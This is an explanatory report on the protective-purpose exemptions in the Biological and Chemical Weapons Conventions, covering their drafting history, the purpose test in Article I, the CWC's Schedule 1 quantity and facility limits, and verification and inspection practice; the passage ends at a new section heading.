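# Protective-purpose exemptions in the biological and chemical weapons treaties

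## What the two conventions ban and why they leave room for protection

Nearly every state has given up germ weapons and poison gas by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. A party to both may still grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, or make a small amount of nerve agent to test a gas mask. The clauses that permit such otherwise banned work because it serves defence are called protective exemptions. Governments need these exemptions, but some have abused them. The Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq each passed off parts of a weapons programme as defensive or civilian work.

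### Germs, toxins and chemicals

A biological weapon generally has two parts, an agent and a means of delivering it. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) for states that have yet to join, describes the agent as either an organism that causes disease, such as a bacterium, virus or fungus, or a toxin. An attacker can target people, livestock or crops.

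A toxin is a poison made by an animal, plant or microbe, or a synthetic version of one. It comes from biology but acts like a chemical, because it does not multiply in the body as a bacterium does. Both treaties cover toxins. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, an explainer from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC's inspections, gives ricin and saxitoxin as examples. Ricin comes from castor bean seeds and saxitoxin from cyanobacteria. The CWC lists both in Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with a high weapons risk and little or no other use.

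Chemical agents form a much wider class. The treaty text that the OPCW publishes defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The best-known military agents fall into a few families. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene injure the lungs. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways. Blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide stop cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme that the nervous system depends on. The legal definition of a chemical weapon also covers the munitions and equipment specifically designed for use with them. Each component counts as a chemical weapon by itself, so a government cannot avoid the definition by storing shells and their filling separately.

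### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol is the oldest of the three agreements still in force. Rissanen, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, traces it to a conference on the arms trade, where France proposed banning the use of poison gas and Poland suggested adding bacteriological weapons. The Protocol, which is barely a page long, was signed on 17 June 1925 and took effect on 8 February 1928. It had 146 parties by April 2025, according to Zanders (2025) in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

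The Protocol is part of the laws of war. It forbids using these weapons in war but leaves states free to develop, make and store them, and it has no means of verification. Many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, so NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, treats it as a promise not to use the weapons first. Nobody needed a protective exemption under such a rule, because a state that could lawfully stockpile the weapons could also study how to survive them.

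By the Second World War, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all had biological programmes, only some of them purely defensive. Lele (2025) points out in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* that Japan's use of biological weapons against China is the only fully documented use by a state in modern times.

Negotiators did not move to ban possession until the end of the 1960s, and then only for biological weapons. In July 1969 Britain proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union objected that the Protocol had treated chemical and biological weapons together and that separating them might speed up the chemical arms race. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, the United States replied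 that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and that many states kept them to deter an attack. Those states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Washington thought biological weapons would be easier to ban and saw no reason to delay that ban until the chemical problem was solved.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare. In the same announcement, he said that American biological work would continue as research on "strictly defined measures of defense, such as immunization". The exemption for protective work therefore predates the treaty.

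The Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971 and accepted a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. Governments signed the BWC on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons and equipment to deliver them for hostile purposes. They may not transfer any of these to anyone else. They had nine months to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful use. Article I, which contains the basic prohibition, does not mention use, but in 1996 the parties formally stated that they regard use as a violation.

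The BWC also committed its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Those talks took two decades and produced the CWC, which was completed in 1992 and opened for signature in Paris in January 1993. The CWC bans the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of chemical weapons, and it requires each party to destroy its weapons and the factories that made them. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, 72,304 tonnes of declared agent from eight states have been destroyed. The last item was a sarin-filled rocket, which a plant in Kentucky destroyed in July 2023.

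### Why neither treaty bans all handling

A total ban on handling dangerous agents would stop most of the work that keeps people alive when an agent gets loose, whether from a weapon or from nature, although it would be simpler to write and far easier to police. Vaccine developers have to study the organism they want to stop. Engineers cannot be sure that a detector will respond to the real agent if they have tested it only on harmless substitutes, and the same is true of masks, decontamination and antidotes. Clinics could not comply with such a ban either, because taking a sample from a patient with plague means possessing plague bacteria. According to Rissanen, the BWC's drafters saw this and gave parties the right to keep otherwise prohibited items for medicine, for vaccines and for defence against biological attack.

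This difficulty is usually called dual use. Knowledge, equipment or material is dual-use when it can be used for both weapons and peaceful or defensive work. Anthrax is an old example. According to Lele's history, Robert Koch isolated the bacterium in the nineteenth century and Louis Pasteur developed a successful vaccine for animals. In 1915 German agents were infecting the Allies' livestock with the same organism.

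The overlap between military and peaceful uses is even clearer in chemistry. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all used as weapons in the First World War, and industry now uses all three in large quantities. Even some Schedule 1 chemicals have medical uses. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* exempts some cancer treatments and some test kits for shellfish poisoning from licensing because they contain very small amounts of versions of listed chemicals. Diplomats encountered the dual-use problem as early as 1925, when they discussed an American proposal to ban poison gas exports. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) presents this episode as the discovery of the dual-use dilemma.

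Under both treaties, therefore, whether an agent is banned depends on the purpose someone holds it for, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, a commodity in a water-treatment works, becomes a chemical weapon once someone releases it to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains in connection with the suspected chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma.

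These reasons cover medicine and industry, but there is a further argument for allowing military protection. A state that scraps its own weapons can no longer answer an attack in kind, and it cannot be certain that its neighbours have scrapped theirs. It is left with masks, detectors and vaccines, and few defence ministries seem likely to accept a treaty that took those away too. Good protection also reduces the benefit of cheating, since an attack on a prepared army or population achieves less.

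The exemption for protective work makes it harder for other governments to tell whether a state is complying. Protective work gives a state live cultures, secure laboratories and people who know how to handle both, all of which a weapons programme would need at the start. Permitted and forbidden programmes may also use the same strains and equipment, so a visitor who finds anthrax in a military laboratory learns very little from that alone. The visitor can learn more from the amount and from what the staff are doing with it, but a government with something to hide can prepare an explanation for either.

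An exemption based on purpose requires four tasks. Someone has to define what counts as protection, and someone has to limit how much protective work a state may do and where. The government running the programme has to supervise its own scientists, and outsiders have to check whether the claim of protection is true. This report covers the tasks in that order, using the Soviet, South African and Iraqi programmes to show how checking went in practice. It ends by applying the same four tasks to exemptions for defensive research on dangerous AI capabilities.

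### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The CWC has an inspectorate and numerical limits. The BWC has neither, and almost every difficulty with the biological exemption is worse for it.

Under the CWC, each party regularly declares certain dual-use chemicals to the OPCW in The Hague and admits its inspectors. A national authority in each country carries out these duties. Britain's compiles the declarations, accompanies the inspections and licenses anyone who wants to hold a Schedule 1 chemical. The treaty also sets numerical limits, including a ceiling of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals per country.

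Routine OPCW industry inspections cover declared sites, so hidden stockpiles have to be found in some other way. Syria is the current example. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs there, part of an Assad-era chemical arsenal that Syria had not previously declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW did, however, have the staff and legal authority to investigate.

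The BWC's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva is so small that UNODA estimates bills of only 21 dollars for Eritrea and 11,922 dollars for Israel if they joined the convention. Since 1986, parties have agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects including their biological defence programmes. No standing body visits laboratories to check the reports.

A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, the Council has never used that power. Any of its five permanent members, which once included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none in December 1971, before anyone had signed it. The French representative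 abstained, partly because he thought the international controls inadequate.

Attempts to fix this have gone on for more than thirty years. Government experts identified 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and a negotiating group followed. A working group is now considering seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and is due to report to the treaty's review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left and still had serious disagreements, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

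Both treaties have nearly universal membership. The BWC has 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed it without ratifying, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The CWC has 193 parties, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not among them. The differences between the two lists matter when judging a particular country's claim. Syria has accepted chemical inspections but not the full obligations of the BWC. North Korea is bound by the BWC, which has no inspectors, but has not joined the CWC, which does.

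### The main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1925 | Governments sign the Geneva Protocol |
| November 1969 | The United States renounces biological weapons and keeps defensive research |
| April 1972 | The BWC opens for signature |
| Early 1970s | The Soviet Union expands its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation |
| March 1975 | The BWC enters into force |
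| 1991 | UN inspectors begin work in Iraq after the Gulf War |
| January 1993 | The CWC opens for signature |
| April 1997 | The CWC enters into force |

The Soviet Union expanded its offensive biological weapons programme in the same years that it signed the BWC. It had drafted the final text with the United States and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that a massive offensive programme had run from the BWC's early days until that year.

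Iraq had signed the BWC but not yet ratified it when it produced biological weapons in quantity. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council had created as part of the terms that ended the Gulf War, uncovered the weapons. They had powers in Iraq that the BWC does not give to anyone.

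## Defining permitted work by its purpose

Whether a government's biological defence work is lawful depends first on Article I of the BWC, which has two paragraphs. The protective exemption is in the first, which covers agents and toxins, while the second, on weapons and delivery equipment, has no exemption. Negotiators worked on the wording from 1969 to 1971 and added the word "protective" only in the last two months.

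### The words of Article I

The treaty text in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* bans agents and toxins of "types" and in "quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or ...".

The Biological Weapons Convention requires a holder to justify both the type of agent and the quantity. A laboratory may have a good reason to keep a strain of plague but not a tank of it. The treaty gives no figure for any agent, so an outsider can judge the amount only against the work the laboratory claims to be doing. The wording has a small flaw, because the ban covers agents "of types and in quantities" that lack justification. Read very literally, this means the ban applies only when both are unjustified, so a state could keep any amount of an organism for which it had a vaccine project. That reading would defeat the treaty, but drafters who copy the phrase into another law can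 avoid the problem by replacing "and" with "or".

"No justification" is a low bar for the holder, who needs only one adequate peaceful reason. Britain had proposed a higher bar in its draft treaty of 10 July 1969, which banned agents that had no "independent peaceful justification". CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces the draft in full. The draft did not define "independent", but the word would have helped against one excuse. An army that plans to spread a disease wants a vaccine for its own soldiers, and the vaccine work gives it a medical reason to grow the organism. That reason is hardly independent, because it depends on the plan to attack.

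Prophylactic purposes are roughly the medical side of defensive work, such as vaccines, diagnosis and therapy, while protective purposes are the engineering side, such as masks, detectors and decontamination. The word "other" in "other peaceful purposes" implies that prophylactic and protective work must be peaceful too. But the work need not be civilian, so an army may test masks for its own troops.

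The second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It has no language about types, quantities or justification, so a state cannot defend having a biological bomb on the grounds that it has only one or intends to learn from it. The state can, however, argue about the word "designed". According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the United States considers it permissible to develop an individual munition in order to test it for defensive purposes. This position has to rest on the claim that such a device is designed for a test and not for war. Critics can reply that a working copy of a weapon has a weapon's design, whatever its makers intend.

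The word "designed" also excludes ordinary equipment. The British draft defined prohibited equipment by its purpose, so it would have covered a farm sprayer that an army bought for an attack. The second paragraph of the final text probably does not cover that sprayer unless someone adapts it, although the agent in its tank still violates the first paragraph.

### How the wording changed

Three versions show most of what happened between the British proposal and the final text.

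| | British draft, July 1969 | US-Soviet draft, 5 August 1971 | Revised draft, 28 September 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | "Prophylactic or other purposes", with an independent peaceful justification | "Prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | "Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" |
| Research | Banned if aimed at prohibited production | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
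| Development of weapons | No express ban | Banned | Banned |
| Use | Expressly banned | No express ban | No express ban |
| "Never in any circumstances" | Applies to use | Absent | Applies to development, production and possession |
| Toxins | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered, whatever their origin or method of production |

The largest loss was the proposed ban on research. Britain had wanted parties not to "conduct, assist or permit research" aimed at making the forbidden agents and equipment. An earlier British working paper had also suggested ways to check research. Civil health authorities would have access to any research that might lead to accusations, and the work would be open to international investigation if required and to the public as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed.

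Britain's 1970 draft still contained the ban, but the identical texts that the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted on 5 August 1971 did not (Office of the Historian, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*, 1971). Both *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* and *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* attribute the omission to the American and Soviet drafters. This is consistent with what Joseph Godber, a British minister, told Parliament in November 1971, that the final text came directly from a Soviet redraft tabled that March (Hansard, 1971).

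*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says that the two powers also deleted on-site verification from the British draft. This looks like a mistake, or at least an overstatement, because the 1969 draft provided for investigations after a complaint but not for routine inspections. In spring 1971, Henry Kissinger told President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification.

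It is harder to establish why the drafters dropped research. Kissinger and Secretary of State William Rogers described the differences between the British and Soviet drafts to Nixon without mentioning research. Godber named only the ban on use and the complaints procedure as the main differences. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, gave no reason in its report to the UN. The CNTR Monitor, a German publication on arms control research, presumes the reason was that so much of biology is dual-use that any ban on particular kinds of research would obstruct legitimate work.

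A second motive for leaving research out of the ban is plausible, though the evidence doesn't prove what the drafters were thinking. Governments could hardly have policed a research ban without the access to laboratories that Britain had described, and Kissinger reported that effective on-site verification would be extraordinarily intrusive for both the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States had also decided in 1969 to keep some research into offensive aspects for defence.

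The change did less damage than it first appears, because the final text bans the development of biological weapons, which the British draft of 1969 did not. The treaty therefore covers work that turns a laboratory result into a weapon, but not the work before it. Governments have never agreed on where research stops and development begins, so a state whose early work is discovered can call it research. The University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024) quotes a remedy proposed by Nicholas Sims, a historian of the treaty. A review conference could state that the parties recognise an obligation phrased in the old British wording, on the ground that research and development are too closely related for a ban on one to work without limits on the other. The parties have not adopted the idea.

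### Whether "protective" allows a deterrent

The Netherlands and Italy suggested adding "protective" during the 1971 talks. The word was not in the superpowers' joint text of 5 August and first appeared in the revised draft of 28 September. According to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the American and Soviet delegates said the word made clear that states could develop devices or methods for protecting individuals or populations against biological agents, but in no sense provided a basis for getting round the treaty. The conference recorded no similar explanation of "prophylactic".

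A government might still claim that a stock of biological weapons protects its people by deterring an attack. Governments say this about nuclear weapons, and many parties to the Geneva Protocol had kept a right to retaliate with biological weapons. The account of Article I in the conference's report leaves very little room for deterrence or retaliation, though it mentions neither by name.

A deterrent stock is illegal under the BWC, although the treaty does not say so expressly. The explanation of "protective" refers to devices and methods that protect people from an agent, and a stock of the agent does not do that. The phrase "never in any circumstances", restored to the text at the suggestion of Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic), covers even the case of an enemy's first strike. The American, Soviet and British delegates all said that the treaty would stay in effect in wartime.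 In connection with Egypt's phrase, the American and Soviet delegates also made statements about reservations to the Geneva Protocol as they applied to biological weapons. The second paragraph of Article I bans equipment designed for use "in armed conflict" as well as for hostile purposes, so a state cannot make a retaliatory weapon legal by calling it defensive.

The treaty's lack of a ban on use left a smaller doubt. Godber told Parliament that Britain had spent most of its effort in 1971 trying to make sure the treaty covered use. Kissinger passed on to Nixon the American view that a ban on possession and production would achieve the same thing. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), later review conferences reasoned similarly that use is a violation because a state must possess a weapon before it can use it.

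### A purpose or a list

The drafters could have banned named agents instead. The idea was familiar in Geneva, where Italy submitted a paper in 1971 on the problems of compiling such a list for chemical weapons. With a list, laboratory directors know exactly what is forbidden, inspectors can test for banned organisms, and prosecutors do not have to prove what anyone meant to do with them.

A purpose test leaves uncertainty about which work is permitted. The international lawyer Richard Falk complained in 1984 that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, which both invited abuse and concealed it. Tom Dashiell, who was then running the Pentagon's expansion of biological defence, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to develop. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reports the exchange.

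Dashiell's reply is a little self-serving, since the official's own programme benefited from the vagueness, but a list of banned organisms would not have removed the difficulty. It would have had to include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, which vaccine developers and hospitals need. The drafters would then have written exceptions for medicine and defence, and applying those exceptions would again have required judging intent.

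Lists also go out of date. Nobody in 1971 could have named the organisms that genetic engineers would later be able to alter or build. A purpose test covers these organisms, and synthetic as well as natural toxins, without any change to the treaty. If a list were part of the BWC, updating it could leave parties with different lists, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

Defenders of the purpose test can also point out that courts routinely infer intent from conduct, and that Article I names two things an outsider can observe, the type of agent and the quantity. But a quantity is informative only when someone has set a limit. Howlett and Simpson wrote in 1991 that states might need to retain small amounts to develop defensive equipment, and there is still no agreed figure for "small".

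The purpose of research may be no easier to judge from the type of work. In 1970, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who later wrote *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, tried to find features that separate offensive from defensive research. The researcher concluded that one could perhaps tell them apart, but largely by relying on what one already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme, and later admitted that this reasoning was circular.

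A treaty can use a list to determine what laboratories must report and a purpose test to determine what they may not do. The CWC combines the two for chemicals, and negotiators later tried something similar for the BWC. This seems the better design because if the drafters leave an agent off the list, laboratories don't have to report it, but a weapon made from it is still illegal.

### Attempts to define the terms

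The parties have recorded shared understandings of Article I at the treaty's review conferences, held about every five years. Their statements on use closed a gap, but others have mostly repeated the article's purpose test. In 1991, for instance, the parties agreed that open-air experiments with harmful pathogens or toxins were inconsistent with Article I if they had no prophylactic, protective or other peaceful justification. This made clear that Article I applies to outdoor releases, but not which ones are justified.

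The parties made the most serious attempt at definition in the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which they created in 1994 to negotiate a protocol strengthening the treaty. The group recorded that it held separate talks on definitions, which Ali Mohammadi of Iran was leading in 1997. Progress was slow, and in April 1999 the draft in the group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) still listed all the permitted purposes together, from industrial and agricultural to prophylactic and protective.

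By August the delegates had a version that separated them. It was in square brackets, the usual sign that they had not agreed on it, and the old list stood beside it as an alternative. The BWC Ad Hoc Group proposed these meanings:

- Prophylactic purposes involve identifying, preventing and treating diseases caused by biological agents and toxins.
- Protective purposes are "directly linked with protection from biological weapons".
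- Other peaceful purposes are industrial, agricultural, veterinary, research, medical and pharmaceutical.

The words "directly linked" would have been a useful addition because they require a close connection between the work and the defence, but they would not have settled the hardest cases. A scientist who makes a pathogen more dangerous to test a vaccine against it can claim a direct link, and so can one who builds a weapon to test a detector. The third definition might have made matters worse because it counted research as a peaceful purpose without limiting the kind, so a government could also have described suspicious work as research.

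Delegates to the BWC Ad Hoc Group disagreed mainly over whether they could define these words at all. One side argued that defining any term in Article I would amend the treaty without going through its amendment procedure, which the group had no mandate to do. The other side answered that a verification system could not work without the definitions and that adopting them would not amend the treaty. The group recorded both views in a footnote without saying which governments held them.

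The objection had some merit, since a definition can narrow a ban by accident. For example, the same draft defined "hostile purposes", also in brackets, as the use of these weapons by a state, which taken literally would have left out terrorist groups. The opposing argument was also strong, because inspectors need to know what counts as protection before they can report that a laboratory has gone beyond it. The delegates never resolved the disagreement, and the definitions lapsed when the protocol failed in 2001.

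The 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention set up the present working group. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference, said that no issue would be off the table in the group and that it could consider legally binding measures (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024).

### One culture in three projects

Suppose a military laboratory holds ten litres of a dangerous pathogen in culture. The strain, the vessel and the staff's training stay the same, and only the project changes.

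A vaccine project has a prophylactic purpose, and Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention permits the type of agent it uses. The plan of work determines whether Article I also permits ten litres of culture. The scientists should be able to show which experiments will use the culture and roughly how much each one needs, although Article I does not require them to show this to anyone.

A detector project has a protective purpose, and the treaty text has clearly allowed such work since September 1971. The quantity may be harder to defend. If a laboratory holds ten litres of material and the planned trials account for only two, the project does not justify the other eight. The laboratory then has to find another peaceful use for them or destroy them.

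In a weapons project, all ten litres are illegal, and even a single test tube would be. The state has broken the treaty before anyone builds a device, and it also violates the second paragraph once its engineers start to develop one.

Article I thus gives a clear answer in each case to someone who knows the facts. But a visitor to the laboratory sees a vessel and a file labelled "vaccine", and Article I doesn't help the visitor establish whether the label is accurate. Even if the vaccine is real, the government could want it for troops who will spread the disease. Britain's word "independent" would have dealt with that case fairly directly. Under the final text, an accuser has to argue, surely correctly, that vaccine work in support of an attack is not peaceful, and then prove that someone is planning the attack.

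Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also promise not to "retain" agents without justification. When a vaccine project ends, the justification for keeping its culture may end too, even though the culture itself has not changed. To stay within Article I, a laboratory therefore needs a written reason for each stock, with an amount and a date, and someone must review it whenever the project changes or closes.

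## Limiting quantities and sites for chemical agents

The CWC has a purpose test much like the BWC's, but for the most dangerous chemicals it also sets limits in tonnes, kilograms and litres. If an inspector finds 1.2 tonnes of nerve agent in a defence laboratory, that amount breaches the treaty regardless of what the laboratory intended to do with it.

### Purpose and amount in Article II

The OPCW's text of Article II excludes toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes from the definition of a chemical weapon, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* describes the condition on types and quantities as an objective element that protects against abuse of the purpose test.

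The Chemical Weapons Convention's wording also avoids the flaw in Article I of the BWC, because it places the condition on types and quantities in the exemption instead of the ban. A holder loses the exemption if either the types or the quantities of chemicals don't fit the permitted purpose. The sentence was already in its final form in a draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the convention.

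Article II lists four groups of permitted purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes
- protective purposes, meaning those "directly related" to defence against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not involve chemical weapons or rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
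- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The definition of protective purposes covers more than war, since a fire brigade preparing for a chlorine leak is also protecting people against a toxic chemical. The words "directly related" rule out a stockpile that protects only by deterring an enemy. They are less help in deciding whether a laboratory may make a new agent to test existing masks against it, and the same is true of the "directly linked" wording once proposed for the BWC.

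### The limits in Part VI

The figures are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces. They apply only to Schedule 1 chemicals, which states may make only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This list is shorter than the one for other chemicals, so a state may not make sarin for industry or for its police.

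Each country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year, whether by making them, importing them or withdrawing them from old weapons stocks. Even within these limits, the types and quantities must be "strictly limited" to what can be justified for the purpose. A state that holds 900 kilograms of VX for a test programme that needs only nine kilograms has broken the treaty, even though it holds less than a tonne.

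Part VI then limits where a state may produce these chemicals.

| Site | Permitted purposes | Most it may make in a year | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | Up to the national ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other protective facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
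| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

The single small-scale facility also has limits on its equipment. Its production lines must not be set up to run continuously. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the total volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. These rules limit how fast a government could build up an illegal stock, but they do not by themselves keep output below a tonne, since staff can run one batch after another. The rules are also easy to check, because an inspector can measure a vessel before the plant has made anything.

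The 100-gram laboratory threshold does not apply to protective work. If a military laboratory wants one gram of sarin to test a mask filter, the sarin must come from the small-scale facility, the one other protective facility, an existing stock or abroad. A university chemist may make the same amount to study an enzyme without the OPCW being notified.

It makes sense to treat defence more strictly, because a defence laboratory has the best cover for weapons work. But the rule depends on what the work is called. Part VI does not define research, and a defence ministry can pay for a university project, so the national authority that licenses the work has to decide whether it has been labelled honestly. Even a gram made at a university counts towards the country's one-tonne limit, though nobody has to report it to The Hague. A small drafting slip also leaves out exactly 100 grams, because the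 laboratory rule covers amounts below that and the next rule covers amounts above it.

### How the two ceilings work together

A state can stay well under the annual ceiling on acquiring Schedule 1 chemicals and still break the one-tonne ceiling on holding them. If it begins the year with 0.7 tonne, makes 0.2 tonne in spring and imports 0.2 tonne in autumn, it acquires only 0.4 tonne that year, but the import raises its holdings from 0.9 to 1.1 tonnes. The same import would be legal if the state's laboratories used up 0.1 tonne over the summer.

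A state can also break the annual ceiling while never holding as much as a tonne. If it makes 0.6 tonnes, uses all of it in tests and then makes another 0.6 in the same year, its stock never exceeds 0.6 tonnes but it has acquired 1.2. With only a limit on holdings, a plant could run all year while the government claimed that testing had consumed the output, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

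The OPCW might not learn of either breach quickly. A state declares its planned production at least 90 days before the year begins, and has until 90 days after the year ends to declare what it actually did. The report on the small-scale facility must include the methods used, the listed ingredients, the amount of each chemical made and consumed, and the largest amount stored at any time. Inspectors can compare these figures with one another, but the storage figure covers only that facility. A laboratory that uses Schedule 1 chemicals without making them appears in the paperwork only as the recipient of a shipment, so the OPCW has to work out the national total from several declarations.

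Imports are easier to track. A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party and only for the four permitted purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. The parties later relaxed the notice rule for saxitoxin, which laboratories need for medical and diagnostic work. For shipments of five milligrams or less for those uses, governments need only notify the OPCW by the time of transfer.

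The notifications seem to work. Seventeen states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both the sending and receiving states had reported all but one (OPCW, 2025). By contrast, 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which have more industrial uses, showed discrepancies.

### What inspectors check

A state that plans a new Schedule 1 facility must send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before work begins and agree on inspection procedures. Part VI provides for inspections and on-site monitoring instruments. The number of inspections depends on the chemicals, the plant and the work done there.

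Part VI gives inspectors a narrower task at the small-scale facility than at the 10-kilogram facilities, although the small-scale facility may produce a hundred times as much. At the small-scale facility, they verify that the state has correctly declared the quantities produced and, in particular, that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they also verify that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. The state must still justify its quantities under the general rule, but Part VI does not expressly require inspectors at the small-scale facility to test that justification.

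At the end of 2024, 24 states had a total of 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities, so most had only one. Inspectors visited 11 that year and spent about 21 inspector-days on each, compared with about eight at an ordinary chemical plant. They also visited 11 in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At that rate, inspectors would visit each facility roughly every two and a half years.

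The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections of all kinds in 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but Fernando Arias, then the director-general, warned in March 2026 that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

### Where one tonne came from, and how small it is

The origin of the one-tonne figure is uncertain. The American-Soviet talks of 1976 to 1980 are a plausible source, since those two governments had by far the largest stocks to give up. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* treats these talks as a separate stage of the negotiations.

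Article II also uses the one-tonne figure to define a chemical weapons production facility, which a state must declare and then destroy or convert. The definition excludes plants that can make less than one tonne of a Schedule 1 chemical a year, as well as the single small-scale facility. The drafters seem to have treated a tonne as roughly the boundary between a laboratory's supply and a weapons factory's output.

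The one-tonne limit for each party is tiny compared with the old arsenals. The eight states that declared stocks had about 9,000 tonnes each on average. If all 193 parties held a full tonne, their combined 193 tonnes would equal 0.27 per cent of the 72,304 tonnes declared. An army preparing for chemical war on the scale that Cold War planners expected would need far more than one tonne.

The one-tonne ceiling, however, looks generous compared with what defence needs. The drafters thought 10 kilograms a year, one per cent of that amount, was enough for a second protective facility. The possessor states withdrew only 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes while they were destroying their stocks. The ceiling is also the same for every party, so San Marino may hold as much as China. Equal limits are probably easier to negotiate than a formula based on need, but they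 leave most countries with a ceiling far above what they could justify.

### Yearly reports on protection

Article X preserves each party's right to research, develop, make and use means of protection against chemical weapons. In 1987, when the treaty was still a draft, the Federation of American Scientists expected chemical protection to replace chemical deterrence. Article X also gives a party that faces an attack, or the threat of one, the right to request help through the OPCW. About 82 states have offered or provided assistance, but the voluntary fund for it held only about 1.7 million euros at the end of 2025, so a government would be unwise to neglect its own masks and detectors.

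In return, each party must report to the OPCW every year on its national protective programme, but most do not. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 69 states that reported during 2025, of which 17 said they had no programme or protective measures. Since the treaty took effect, 165 of the 193 parties have reported at least once.

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) includes the 24 states that had declared planned work at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026. Six of them did not report on protection during 2025: Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea. For these six, the OPCW had a figure for planned production but no current account of any defence programme it might supply. That doesn't suggest illegal work, since a facility may serve medicine or research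 and a government may have missed the deadline.

Russia and Germany, by contrast, both reported on protection in 2025 but were not among the 24 states. They may be testing equipment with imported chemicals, older supplies or harmless substitutes, all of which is lawful. But protective work cannot use the laboratory threshold. Evidence that either state was making nerve agent for defence at an undeclared site would therefore establish a breach, even if the purpose was genuinely defensive, whereas the BWC has no comparable rule for an accuser to invoke.

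### Murder, unlisted agents and knowledge

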